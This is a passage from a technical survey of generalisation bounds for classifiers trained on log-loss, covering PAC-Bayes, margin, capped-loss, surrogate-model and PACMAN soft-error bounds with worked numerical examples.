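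*PAC-Bayes bounds* apply to a randomised classifier, which draws its weights from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Training may choose Q freely, but the prior P must not depend on the training data. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) gives the standard theorem:

kl(E_train ‖ E) ≤ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n / δ)) / n

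Here E_train and E are averages over Q, and kl(q ‖ p) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. The penalty is small if training did not move Q far from P. Pinsker's inequality turns the theorem into a more familiar square-root bound, in which E is at most E_train plus the square root of half the right-hand side.

The original form is much tighter when the training error is near zero. Suppose KL(Q ‖ P) is 500 nats, n is 50,000, the confidence level is 95% and the randomised classifier makes no training errors. The square-root bound limits the error rate to 7.1%, while the original form limits it to 1.0%.

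The training loss can be far from the measure in the bound. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a language model with four billion parameters that learns from automatically checked answers. They first trained a large "teacher" update to the model by reinforcement learning, then trained a student to imitate the teacher token by token. The student had only a tiny set of adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. On database queries, the teacher's reward was 1 for a correct result, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed query. The bound is on plain accuracy, which neither stage of training optimised.

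Zhu and colleagues computed bounds at 95% confidence for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's and 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy. The compression was essential, since a standard low-rank update of the same model gave vacuous bounds. The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same distribution as the training questions.

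This workaround is valid, but it takes the training error as an observed number and does not explain why minimising log-loss should have made it small. For a network with no training errors, the bound depends only on complexity, even if the training log-loss is still changing.

The mismatch returns when engineers train a network to minimise the bound itself, because the error count inside the bound has no useful gradient. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) proposes a method for optimising bounds on the 0-1 loss despite this, and reports tests of its bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

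### A margin loss between the two

Let M_γ be the share of training examples whose margin is at most γ, for some positive γ. This *margin loss* counts every mistake, and it also counts correct answers that won by too little. If an example's margin is at most γ, the true label's probability is at most 1 / (1 + exp(−γ)), so its log-loss is at least ln(1 + exp(−γ)). Averaging over the training set gives

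E_train ≤ M_γ ≤ L_train / ln(1 + exp(−γ))

Setting γ to zero gives the ln 2 inequality. With a larger γ, a very low training log-loss also limits how many training examples can have small positive margins, which the error count does not. In the CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues, the training loss was 0.0001 after 2,000 epochs, so at most about 1.5% of the training images could have had a margin of 5 or less.

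A *margin bound* then limits the population error by M_γ plus a complexity term. For linear classifiers with weights of norm at most W and inputs of norm at most X, it has the form

E ≤ M_γ + constant × XW / (γ√n) + a small term for the confidence level

*A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (Liao, Miranda and colleagues, 2018) quotes the factor XW/√n as the bound on Rademacher complexity for linear functions. Dividing by γ makes the bound depend on the margin relative to the size of the weights. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin, so the same bound holds with γ doubled. Scaling up a model's scores alone therefore cannot improve its margin bound, though it can lower its training log-loss.

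On separable data, gradient descent on log-loss turns the weights towards the maximum-margin separator, which has the largest possible ratio γ/W with no training example below margin γ. The margin bound therefore improves during training, even if the test log-loss grows without limit.

For deep networks, the weights of all the layers enter the complexity term. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, write out a version that Galanti and colleagues proved in 2023:

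E ≤ M_γ + 2√2 (ρ + 1)Λ / (γn) + 3 √(ln(2(ρ + 2)² / δ) / 2n)

Here ρ is the norm of the network. The factor Λ grows with the number of layers, the number of connections into each neuron and the size of the inputs. It also grows like √n, so the middle term shrinks like 1/√n.

Bazinet and colleagues evaluated this bound with γ = 1 on two ordinary networks. The resulting upper limit on the error rate was about 3 million on MNIST and 4 × 10¹⁹ on CIFAR-10. Both are useless, since an error rate can't exceed 1. They attribute these values to training with cross-entropy, which increases the norm. That can't be the whole explanation, because a larger γ would compensate for a common rescaling of the scores. Even if γ were a million times larger and no training example's margin fell below it, the MNIST bound would still exceed 1. Much of the excess probably comes from the bound's worst-case treatment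 of many connected layers.

### Capping the log-loss

Someone who will use a model's probabilities needs a guarantee on the log-loss itself. Hoeffding's inequality and the standard PAC-Bayes theorem don't apply directly, because they require a bounded loss and log-loss has no upper limit.

Lotfi and colleagues give it one by mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform guess. With a mixing share α, each probability p_k becomes

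(1 − α)p_k + α/K

The true label now has a probability of at least α/K, so its log-loss is at most ln(K/α). The labels keep the same order, so every decision stays the same. A variant due to Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues raises probabilities below α/K to that value and leaves the rest unchanged.

With ten classes and 1% mixing, the lowest possible probability is 0.001 and the loss cannot exceed ln 1000, or 6.9. For a model fixed in advance, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives

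L ≤ L_train + 6.9 × 0.0055 = L_train + 0.038

Dividing by ln 2 turns this into a bound on the error rate. The sampling term becomes 5.5 percentage points, compared with 0.55 points for the direct bound. The ratio between the two terms is log₂(K/α), about 10 here.

A larger mixing share lowers the cap but makes even perfect predictions less confident. For a model that puts all its probability on the right label every time, the trade-off looks like this:

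| Mixing share | Highest possible loss | Loss on a perfect prediction | Sampling term | Bound on log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 | 0.094 | 0.025 | 0.120 |
| 1% | 6.9 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| 0.01% | 11.5 | 0.0001 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

Lotfi and colleagues choose α after training. They treat it as another model parameter and include it in the description length, so the bound remains valid.

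For a learned model, the range of the loss multiplies the whole compression or PAC-Bayes penalty. If the 1,000-byte model fits the training data perfectly, the direct bound on its error rate is 24%. With 1% mixing, the bound on its log-loss is 1.64, which is better than the 2.30 of random guessing. Dividing that bound by ln 2 gives a limit of 236% on the error rate, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

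The penalty grows with the square root of the description length, so offsetting a range ten times as large takes a description a hundred times shorter. In this example, the direct bound beats random guessing for models that compress to less than about 14,600 bytes, while the bound obtained through log-loss does so only for models that compress to less than about 140 bytes.

Capping also changes what the log-loss measures. If a model's scores keep growing, nearly every prediction becomes certain. With 1% mixing and ten classes, the loss is then 0.009 on each correct answer and 6.9 on each mistake, so the average loss is about 0.009 + 6.9E, a rescaled version of the error rate E. A bound on this loss therefore doesn't measure how overconfident the original model is, and anyone who relies on the guarantee has to use the mixed probabilities.

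*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) uses the largest loss each model can have on a limited range of inputs, instead of one cap for all models. Lotfi and colleagues had considered a similar approach for language models but rejected it because the largest loss can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

### When only one of the two bounds is useful

Lotfi and colleagues bounded both losses for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of about 50,000. They treated whole documents as the independent examples, because neighbouring tokens depend on one another. To keep the model's description short, they trained only a few numbers. LoRA restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices, subspace training uses a fixed random projection to turn a short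 list of numbers into changes to all the weights, and SubLoRA combines the two methods.

| Training method | Bound on log-loss, in bits per token | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 96.41% |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 100% |
| Subspace only | 14.59 | 96.52% |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 100% |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 99.99% |

With LoRA alone, the log-loss bound is better than guessing, but the error bound is vacuous. The log-loss bound does not imply a useful error bound either. When the model's top guess is wrong, its log loss on that token is at least one bit, so a limit of 12 or 13 bits per token allows errors on every token.

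The two bounds also rank models differently. Among five sizes of GPT-2, the version with 458 million parameters had the best bound on log-loss, 11.95 bits, and the worst on top-1 error, 96.69%. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, only the error bound became vacuous. They suggest that a model can still learn which tokens fit the general context, even when it can rarely pick the exact one.

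These guarantees apply to poor models. The SubLoRA model with the best bound had a validation loss of 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model, and often wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) gave non-vacuous log-loss bounds for much better models, with up to 70 billion parameters, after compressing each weight to two, three or four bits.

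*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) also bounds log-loss. With 200,000 calibration samples, its upper bounds are 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 for random guessing. With 32,000 samples, the GPT-2 Small bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than random guessing and therefore vacuous. Like the earlier bounds in bits, these are far too high to limit the number of wrong tokens.

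### Normalising the weights

In 2018, Liao and colleagues tried to restore the link between training and test loss by removing the scale of the scores. They divided each layer's weights by their Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and measured the log-loss of the resulting network, called the *normalised cross-entropy*. In a ReLU network with no biases after the first layer, this normalisation only rescales the scores, so the predicted classes stay the same.

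Liao and colleagues wanted networks that fitted the training set equally well but generalised differently, so they trained them first on images with some of the labels scrambled, then on the correct labels. Every network ended with no training errors, but those that had started with more scrambled labels did worse on test data. For a five-layer network on CIFAR-10, the ordinary training and test losses showed no apparent relation.

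After normalisation, test loss was almost exactly a linear function of training loss. For a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the line had a slope of 0.836 and an intercept of 0.377, and it accounted for 99.98% of the variation in test loss (R² = 0.9998). Liao and colleagues concluded that classical generalisation bounds are tight when applied to normalised networks.

They then added networks trained entirely on random labels. These networks had zero training error and did no better than chance on test data, a gap of about 90 percentage points in error rate, yet their normalised log-loss was almost the same on training and test data.

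This happens because normalisation shrinks the scores almost to zero. In their MNIST experiment, the average score of the top label was 60.6 before normalisation and 0.027 afterwards. If the other nine scores are zero, a correct answer then has a log-loss of 2.279 and a wrong one 2.305. Raising the error rate from 0 to 90% increases the average loss by only 0.024. All these losses are close to ln 10 (2.303), the loss of a uniform guess.

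For scores this small, the log-loss is very nearly linear:

L ≈ ln K − average of (the true label's score − the mean score)

The normalised loss therefore measures how far the true label's score exceeds the mean score, on average. A network can classify every training image correctly by a tiny margin and misclassify test images, yet have nearly the same loss on both. Fitting random labels seems to require this kind of solution, with large weights and a margin that is small relative to them.

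The R² of 0.9998 is not an artefact of the small scale, because R² does not depend on units. Among networks that differ only in their pretraining, the normalised training loss predicted the normalised test loss. The evidence from the random-label networks is weaker. Liao and colleagues fitted one line, with an R² of 0.9999, only to those networks and to networks with no scrambled pretraining, and a line through two tight clusters always fits well. Another fit that included random-label networks had an R² of 0.972.

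Liao and colleagues said they could not prove that a lower normalised loss means fewer errors, though it roughly did in their plots. Even so, a small gap in one loss need not mean a small gap in the other, as with the random-label networks.

### Certifying a network through a simpler one

Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds work best for networks trained with the bound in mind. Bazinet and colleagues propose a way to certify an ordinary network f, however it was trained. They train a second, simpler model h that has a good bound, then measure how often f and h disagree. They call h a *surrogate model*, a term unrelated to *surrogate loss*.

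Whenever f is wrong and h is right, the two have chosen different labels. Therefore

error rate of f ≤ error rate of h + rate of disagreement

A standard bound limits the error rate of h. Bazinet and colleagues estimate the disagreement between the two models by running both on fresh inputs and counting how often their predictions differ. They then take the highest disagreement rate compatible with that count at the chosen confidence level. The inputs need no labels, because the comparison uses only the two models' predictions.

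Log-loss is harder to handle because two models can choose the same label and have very different losses. Bazinet and colleagues measure the average absolute difference between the two models' losses, which requires the true labels. A bound based on differences in probability would be vacuous, because log-loss is extremely steep when a probability is small. They mix 0.1% of a uniform guess into the predictions, which for ten classes gives a lowest probability of 0.0001 and a maximum loss of 9.21. At that lowest probability, the slope of the loss is 10,000, so the bound would have to multiply differences in probability by 10,000.

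They tested the method on a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, at a 99% confidence level. They reserved a tenth of the training data for validation and a fifth of the rest to measure disagreement. The table shows the resulting bounds for the original networks, by type of surrogate model.

| Surrogate model | MNIST error | CIFAR-10 error | MNIST log-loss | CIFAR-10 log-loss |
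|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% | 0.074 | 0.686 |
| Compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% | 0.176 | 1.785 |
| Randomised network (PAC-Bayes) | 4.83% | 28.13% | 0.259 | 1.420 |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% | 1.267 | 7.494 |
| Measured on test data, no bound | 0.50% | 5.84% | 0.015 | 0.225 |

Pick-To-Learn trains on a small subset of the examples that it selects itself. On CIFAR-10, its upper bound on the error rate is 57%, much better than the 90% from random guessing, but its upper bound on log-loss is 7.49, far worse than the 2.30 from guessing. The contrast arises partly because Pick-To-Learn has a tight bound specific to errors but only a general one for log-loss.

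Bounding the error rate directly also gives much tighter limits than converting the log-loss bounds. Dividing the best log-loss limits in the table by ln 2 gives error-rate limits of 10.7% on MNIST and 98.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with direct limits of 1.79% and 17.36%.

The random-subset method has the tightest bounds because it effectively tests the surrogate on held-out data. The surrogate never trains on the remaining labelled examples, so they can serve as its test set, and its complexity does not affect the bound. The compressed and randomised surrogates also began with ordinary training on between 20% and 70% of the data, and their bounds use only the rest.

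All these error bounds are well above the true error rates, partly because the method counts some of the surrogate's mistakes twice. If the surrogate h has a higher error rate than f, the two must disagree at a rate at least equal to the difference between their error rates. The bound for f therefore can't be lower than twice h's error rate, minus f's error rate. The randomised surrogate for CIFAR-10 had a test error of 11.33%, so no amount of extra data could have brought the bound for f below about 16.8%.

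For log-loss, the method seems to have no practical advantage, because it requires labelled examples on which f did not train, and those examples could test f directly. If the ResNet-18 did as well on the 9,000 images set aside as it did on the test set, a direct test would bound its log-loss at about 0.27, compared with 0.686 in the table. If labels were available for the error bound too, a direct test would bound the error rate below 7%. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) notes that the best bounds for neural networks remain much weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data.

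The method is more useful when labels are scarce or the loss is less steep. In experiments with product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues bounded a Huber loss on the predicted probabilities. This loss grows quadratically for small differences and linearly for large ones. Its slope was at most 0.2, so unlabelled reviews were enough. The highest possible loss was 0.18. The bound was 0.059 for the language model DistilBERT, which had a measured loss of 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, which had a measured loss of 0.010.

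Unlabelled data can also bound the difference between two networks when neither has a useful bound of its own. Bazinet and colleagues compared each of the same two language models with a version of it that stores each weight in four bits. With the better compression method for each model, they could guarantee that the error rate would change by at most about two percentage points, but the guarantee does not cover log-loss.

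## A bound from training log-loss straight to test error

Most bounds on the error rate start from the number of training mistakes, even for networks trained on log-loss. Vera and colleagues start from the training log-loss instead. They call their analysis PACMAN, for "PAC-style bounds accounting for the Mismatch between Accuracy and Negative log-loss". The theorems and experiments below come from their 2021 version. The abstract of the journal version, published in *Information and Inference* in March 2024, describes the same method.

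### Soft error

PACMAN does not bound the error rate directly. Suppose a classifier draws its answer at random from its own probabilities instead of giving the top-ranked label. The *soft error* R is the chance that this answer is wrong on a new example:

R = 1 − population average of p_y

In the ten-point example from the first section, Model A gives the true label a probability of 0.99 on nine points and 0.0001 on the tenth. Its soft error is 10.9%, close to its error rate of 10%. Model B gives the true label 0.6 on seven points and 0.4 on the other three, so its soft error is 46%, far above its error rate of 30%.

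Soft error is easier to connect to log-loss than the error rate is, because both soft error and log-loss depend only on the true label's probability. To put them on the same scale, Vera and colleagues work with −ln(1 − R). If a model gives the true label the same probability p on every example, then −ln(1 − R) is −ln p, which is also its log-loss. If the probability varies, Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

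−ln(1 − R) ≤ L

The two sides are 0.616 and 0.632 for model B, and 0.115 and 0.930 for model A. The gap is much wider for model A because its one terrible prediction adds 9.21 to the total log-loss but at most 1 to the total soft error.

PACMAN studies the gap −ln(1 − R) − L_train. This is a mixed gap, but both terms now have the same unit, so changing the base of the logarithm can't change its sign.

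### From soft error to ordinary error

If the top-ranked label is wrong, the true label has a probability of at most 1/2, so a random draw is wrong at least half the time. Each ordinary mistake therefore adds at least 1/2 to the total soft error, and a correct answer adds at least zero. On average, R is at least E/2, or

E ≤ 2R

A model needs the full factor of two only if it gives the true label almost 1/2 on each of its mistakes and almost 1 everywhere else. Whether the factor matters for an ordinary network depends on its mean confidence c, the average probability of its top-ranked label. The true label never has a higher probability than the top-ranked one, so R is at least 1 − c. If c is no higher than the accuracy, 1 − c is at least E, and the factor disappears:

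E ≤ R

This covers underconfident models and calibrated ones, whose mean confidence equals their accuracy. For an overconfident model, E can exceed R by at most the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which is never larger than the expected calibration error. After temperature scaling, the ResNet-110 that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 had an expected calibration error of 1.26%, so its error rate was at most about 1.3 percentage points above its soft error.

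In the other direction, Vera and colleagues prove that R ≤ E + 1 − c. The two errors are therefore equal for a model that is always certain. A calibrated model can still have a much higher soft error than error rate. For example, if one of two labels has probability 0.7 at every input, a model that gives that label probability 0.7 has an error rate of 30% but a soft error of 42%.

### The likelihood ratio

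Write p_y(i) for the probability that the model gives to the true label of training example i. Because L_train is the average of −ln p_y(i), the gap is

−ln(1 − R) − L_train = (1/n) Σ ln[p_y(i) / (1 − R)] = (1/n) ln W

where W is the product of the n factors p_y(i) / (1 − R).

W is a likelihood ratio. Suppose the model draws a random label for each example in the population, and we keep only the examples where this label is right. This makes each example p_y / (1 − R) times as likely, so examples on which the model does well become more common. W is the likelihood of the training set if all n examples came from this filtered population, divided by its likelihood under the real one. A large W means that the training set looks as if somebody had selected it to suit the model, as an overfitted model's training set does.

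For a model fixed before anyone draws the data, W has mean one. The average of p_y over the population is 1 − R, so each factor has mean one, and the factors are independent. Markov's inequality says that a positive quantity with mean one exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

−ln(1 − R) ≤ L_train + (1/n) ln(1/δ)

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generalises this step to any sequence of random quantities X_t, where the distribution of each may depend on the earlier ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, simultaneously for every sample size, the sum of −ln E[exp(−X_t) | past] is at most the sum of the X_t plus ln(1/δ). If X_t is the log-loss of a fixed model on independent examples, this is the PACMAN inequality.

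A trained model depends on the training set, so its W need not have mean one. If training chooses from a finite class H of |H| models, we can allow each model a failure probability of δ/|H|. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class then satisfies

R ≤ 1 − exp(−L_train − (1/n) ln(|H|/δ))

With 50,000 training examples, 95% confidence and a class of 2^10,000 models (the number that 10,000 bits can describe), the complexity term is (6,931 + 3)/50,000, or 0.139. If the training log-loss is 0.03, the soft error is at most 1 − exp(−0.169), or 15.5%, and the error rate is at most twice that, 31%. If the model is known not to be overconfident on new data, its error rate is also at most 15.5%.

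Unlike the previous section's bounds on log-loss, this bound doesn't require a cap on the loss, because it limits the soft error, which one very bad prediction can hardly change.

### Counting the training mistakes instead

Counting training mistakes can give a tighter bound on the error rate. In the example above, if the model makes no mistakes on the training set, the standard bound for a finite class, in its binary-KL form, limits the error rate to 13%. A training log-loss of 0.03 allows mistakes on at most 4.3% of the training examples, and even then the same bound gives 23%. Both limits are well below PACMAN's 31%.

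The comparison comes out this way for any finite class. Repeat the PACMAN argument, but replace p_y by 1 on each correct answer and by 1/2 on each mistake. The population average is now 1 − E/2, and Markov's inequality and the union bound give

−ln(1 − E/2) ≤ E_train ln 2 + (1/n) ln(|H|/δ)

E_train ln 2 never exceeds L_train, so this bound is at least as tight as the PACMAN bound followed by doubling. It also resembles a PAC-Bayes bound by Catoni, which *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes. Catoni's bound contains −ln(1 − E(1 − e^(−s))), where the user chooses s > 0. Setting s = ln 2 gives −ln(1 − E/2), but other values of s are often better.

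PACMAN can give a tighter bound on soft error than the binary-KL bound, which we can apply to the training soft error because soft error lies between 0 and 1. If every training example has a log-loss of exactly 0.03, the binary-KL bound gives a limit of 20.7%, compared with PACMAN's 15.5%. If instead 0.3% of the examples have a log-loss of 10 and the rest have almost none, the binary-KL bound gives about 14%, and PACMAN still gives 15.5%.

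PACMAN proves that a low training log-loss guarantees a low error rate when the class of models is small enough, but its bound is not the best way to calculate a guarantee for a particular classifier.

### Where the 1/n comes from

Vera and colleagues stress that their bounds have a sampling term of order 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the usual same-loss bounds. For a finite class H, let u = (1/n) ln(|H|/δ). PACMAN adds u to the training log-loss, and Hoeffding's inequality adds √(u/2) to the training error. PACMAN's term is smaller whenever u is below 1/2. In the example, u is 0.139 and √(u/2) is 0.263. Halving PACMAN's term takes twice as much data, while halving Hoeffding's takes four times as much.

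The training log-loss still fluctuates around the population log-loss by an amount of order 1/√n, like any average. To see why the bound can ignore this, split the gap of a fixed model into two parts:

−ln(1 − R) − L_train = [−ln(1 − R) − L] + [L − L_train]

The second bracket is the fluctuation. The first is zero or negative by Jensen's inequality, and it doesn't shrink as n grows. Suppose the log-loss has a small standard deviation s across examples. The first bracket is then about −s²/2, and the second is typically about s/√n. When s is much larger than 1/√n, the first bracket outweighs the fluctuation. When s is about 1/√n or smaller, the fluctuation is at most of order 1/n. In both cases the gap exceeds zero by at most order 1/n.

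The PACMAN bound on R has a fast rate, but with unlimited data and a fixed model it converges to 1 − exp(−L) rather than to R. If the models have the probabilities given earlier across the whole population, the bound converges to 46.9% for model B, close to the true soft error of 46%, but to 60.5% for model A, whose true soft error is 10.9%. A slower bound that starts from the training soft error would eventually converge to the true soft error for both models.

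This matters less for a large network with a training log-loss near zero, because 1 − exp(−L_train) is then near zero too. Vera and colleagues compare this quantity with the training error for ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100. The two quantities differ in narrow networks, but at ordinary widths the difference is negligible compared with the test error. But the same-loss bounds also have a 1/n rate here. With no training mistakes, the binary-KL bound for a finite class is E ≤ 1 − exp(−u), which is PACMAN's formula with a training log-loss of zero. The 1/√n in Hoeffding's inequality is needed only for models that get a substantial share of the training examples wrong.

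One of the paper's special cases also assumes that n times the gap is σ-subgaussian, meaning that large deviations from its mean are at least as rare as for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The bound then has a term √(2σ² ln(1/δ)) / n, which falls like 1/n if σ stays fixed as n grows. For a fixed model, however, n times the gap is a sum of n independent terms, so its standard deviation is s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the log-loss on one example. Since σ must be at least s√n, the term falls no faster than 1/√n unless the log-loss is the same on every example.

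All these bounds are one-sided, limiting how far −ln(1 − R) can rise above L_train but not how far it can fall below. Since −ln(1 − R) is never negative, it can fall below L_train by at most L_train itself, which is a tiny amount for a network with a tiny training log-loss.

### Replacing the number of models

A real network has far too many possible settings for ln |H| to be useful. Vera and colleagues therefore prove versions that depend on how much the trained model reveals about its training set. One uses the *mutual information* I between the training set and the model, which is zero if training ignores the data and grows as the model depends more closely on the particular examples. On average over training sets,

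average gap ≤ I / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, they also prove that

−ln(1 − R) ≤ L_train + (I + 1) / (nδ)

The second bound divides by δ instead of taking the logarithm of 1/δ. With I = 500 nats and 50,000 examples, the average gap is at most 0.01, but the term in the bound is 0.20 at 95% confidence and 1.0 at 99%. The paper compares this result with a 2018 theorem by Bassily and colleagues, which has the error rate on both sides and the term √((I + 1 + δ) / (2nδ)). That term is 0.32 at 95% confidence.

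Another version uses the Rényi divergence D_β, a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another. At β = 1 it is the KL divergence, and larger values of β give more weight to outcomes that are much likelier under the first distribution than under the second. Let Q and P be the trained distribution and the prior, as in the PAC-Bayes bounds. For any β above 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

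−ln(1 − R) ≤ L_train + (1/n) [D_β(Q ‖ P) + (1 + β/(β − 1)) ln(2/δ)]

An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound covers the average over networks drawn from Q. This one covers the single network that training actually returns.

Because the theorist can choose P, this version can be computed for networks with random noise in their weights. If Q and P are normal distributions with the same variance in every direction, D_2 is twice the KL divergence. With a KL divergence of 500 nats, n = 50,000 and 95% confidence, the extra term is 0.020. A network drawn from Q with almost no training log-loss would have a soft error of at most about 2%.

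Vera and colleagues' main theorem replaces P with the actual distribution of trained models over all possible training sets, and it can also subtract a term. This term tightens the bound when the training sets that would have led to the chosen model are distributed differently from sets of examples on which the model's random labels are all correct. Nobody knows either distribution for a real data set, so the term mainly helps to interpret the bound.

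### The gap as a test for overfitting

Suppose a statistician sees a training set and the model trained on it, and wants to test whether the data are an ordinary sample or come from a distribution tilted towards examples on which this model does well. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test at a given false-alarm rate compares the likelihood ratio of the two hypotheses with a threshold.

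Vera and colleagues show that the logarithm of this ratio, divided by n, is

gap − (1/n) ln C

where C is the average of W when training chooses the model. A threshold of (1/n) ln(1/δ) keeps the rate of false alarms at or below δ. A model breaks the resulting PACMAN bound exactly when the test rejects the "ordinary sample" explanation, so δ is both the bound's failure probability and the test's false-alarm rate.

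For a fixed model, C is 1. For a finite class, C is at most |H|, because the W of the chosen model can't exceed the sum of W over all models, and each term in that sum has mean 1. This recovers the finite-class bound without a separate union bound.

C can also be estimated for smooth parametric models. If the class includes a model that always guesses uniformly, and the usual conditions for maximum likelihood hold, then in large samples the average gap is at most about ν/(2n), where ν is the number of parameters. One of those conditions is that different weights give different models, and Vera and colleagues acknowledge that large networks typically don't satisfy it.

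### The Fashion-MNIST experiment

To examine the gap in practice, Vera and colleagues trained fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST. Each network had two hidden layers of equal width, and they trained each width 20 times. The table gives averages for some of the widths. Its last column is ν/(2n), calculated here for the data set's standard 60,000 training images.

| Units per hidden layer | Training log-loss | Test error | Soft test error | PACMAN gap | ν/(2n) |
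|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.509 | 20.4% | 27.7% | −0.179 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.207 | 14.2% | 16.8% | −0.023 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.091 | 13.6% | 14.5% | 0.066 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 0.043 | 12.3% | 12.8% | 0.094 | 0.46 |
| 256 | 0.034 | 10.7% | 11.1% | 0.084 | 2.2 |
| 1,024 | 0.026 | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.086 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 0.026 | 10.3% | 10.6% | 0.086 | 167 |

The test error is below the soft test error at every width, so the factor of two was unnecessary here. The gap falls from 7.3 percentage points at 4 units to 0.3 at 4,096, as we would expect if the larger networks were more certain of their answers.

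Jensen's inequality explains why the gap changes sign. If the training log-loss converges to the population log-loss for all models in the class at once, the gap converges to −ln(1 − R) − L, which is zero or negative. The networks with 4 to 16 units, which can't memorise much, have negative gaps. The larger networks bring their training log-loss close to zero while the soft error stays above 10%, so the gap is positive, and only then does a PACMAN bound have to account for overfitting.

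But the gap is a poor guide to which network is best. The network with 4 units has the smallest gap but makes twice as many errors as the one with 4,096. Between 4 and 64 units, the test error falls by 8 percentage points, but the gap rises by 0.27 because the training log-loss falls faster than the soft error.

Rescaling the scores can still change the gap without changing any decision. If a network makes no training mistakes, scaling its scores up without limit takes L_train to zero and R to E, so the gap approaches −ln(1 − E). Scaling them down towards zero makes every prediction approach uniform and the gap approach zero. For the LeNet-5 baseline in the first section, rescaling could put the gap anywhere between 0 and 0.081 with the test error fixed at 7.74%.

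The parameter count explains little of the measured gap. As the number of units increases from 64 to 4,096, ν/(2n) grows from 0.46 to 167, while the gap stays between 0.08 and 0.10.

The table also shows how weak the mutual-information bound must be at high confidence. The average gap is at most I/n, so a network with a typical gap of 0.086 must share at least 0.086 × 60,000, or about 5,100 nats, with its training set. The 95% bound divides I/n by 0.05, so its extra term is at least 20 times the average gap, or 1.7. Even with the smallest possible I, the bound on the widest network's soft error is about 82%, compared with a measured 10.6%. Doubling 82% to bound the error rate gives more than 100%, which is uninformative.

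### Measuring the information terms

Vera and colleagues did not evaluate their bounds on the Fashion-MNIST networks, and the mutual information would have been very hard to obtain. It depends on how the trained weights vary across all possible training sets, and an engineer has only one. If training is deterministic and the data are continuous, the mutual information is usually infinite. Rounding the weights makes it finite, but it may still be too large to be useful, since a million 32-bit weights can hold up to 22 million nats.

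Vera, Piantanida and Rey Vega had met a related difficulty in *Understanding the Behaviour of the Empirical Cross-Entropy Beyond the Training Distribution* (2019), where they bounded the difference between the log-loss on a finite test set and its population average. The bound's main term involves the mutual information between an input and the network's internal representation of it, and falls like log(n)/√n. They note that even the best estimators of mutual information can give misleading values for high-dimensional data, so they used an upper bound on it based on the KL divergence from a simple auxiliary distribution. In their experiments, the curve for this quantity had a similar shape to the curve for the measured gap, but they plotted the two on different axes to leave out the bound's constants, so the plots don't show how tight the bound is.

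Newer bounds based on conditional mutual information can give useful numbers for networks. They assume 2n labelled examples, with the network trained on a random half. Bazinet and colleagues point out that such a bound either holds only on average or limits the error on the unused half instead of the population error. Anyone with n unused labelled examples could simply test the network on them.

### Two-step routes to the error rate

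Other theorists also bound one loss for a model trained on another, but most first bound the excess surrogate loss over the population, then convert it into excess error. Mao and colleagues do this for the model with the lowest training log-loss in a class. Their sampling term for the log-loss is of order 1/√m for m examples, but the conversion takes a square root, so the guarantee on the error rate improves only like m^(−1/4). If the log-loss can't exceed 6.9 and m is 50,000, the confidence term alone allows 41 percentage points of excess error at 95% confidence, before any allowance for the complexity of the class.

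The hinge loss avoids the square root in the conversion. *Improved generalization bounds for binary linear classification via isoperimetry* (2025) combines a new generalisation bound for the hinge loss with the conversions of Zhang and of Bartlett and colleagues. The resulting excess-error bound does not depend on the number of features. Mai (2024), in *Misclassification excess risk bounds for PAC-Bayesian classification via convexified loss*, aims to bound the excess error of PAC-Bayes classifiers trained on a convex surrogate.

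A bounded loss that lies between the training loss and the count of mistakes can also link the two. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) bounds the test error of networks that train on squared error. The proof uses a ramp loss, which rises in a straight line and then levels off. This loss is at least the count of mistakes and at most the square root of the squared error. For q classes and n examples, the bound includes a term 6q√(ln(2/δ)/n). With ten classes, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, this term alone is 0.52.

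The two-step routes have an advantage when labels are noisy, because they compare the classifier with the best one available, whereas PACMAN bounds the total soft error. If the likelier of two labels always has probability 0.7, a model that predicts the true probabilities has a log-loss of 0.611. Even with unlimited data, PACMAN's bound on that model's soft error is 45.7%. This is close to the actual soft error of 42%, but it doesn't show that the lowest achievable error rate is 30%.

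### When several answers are correct

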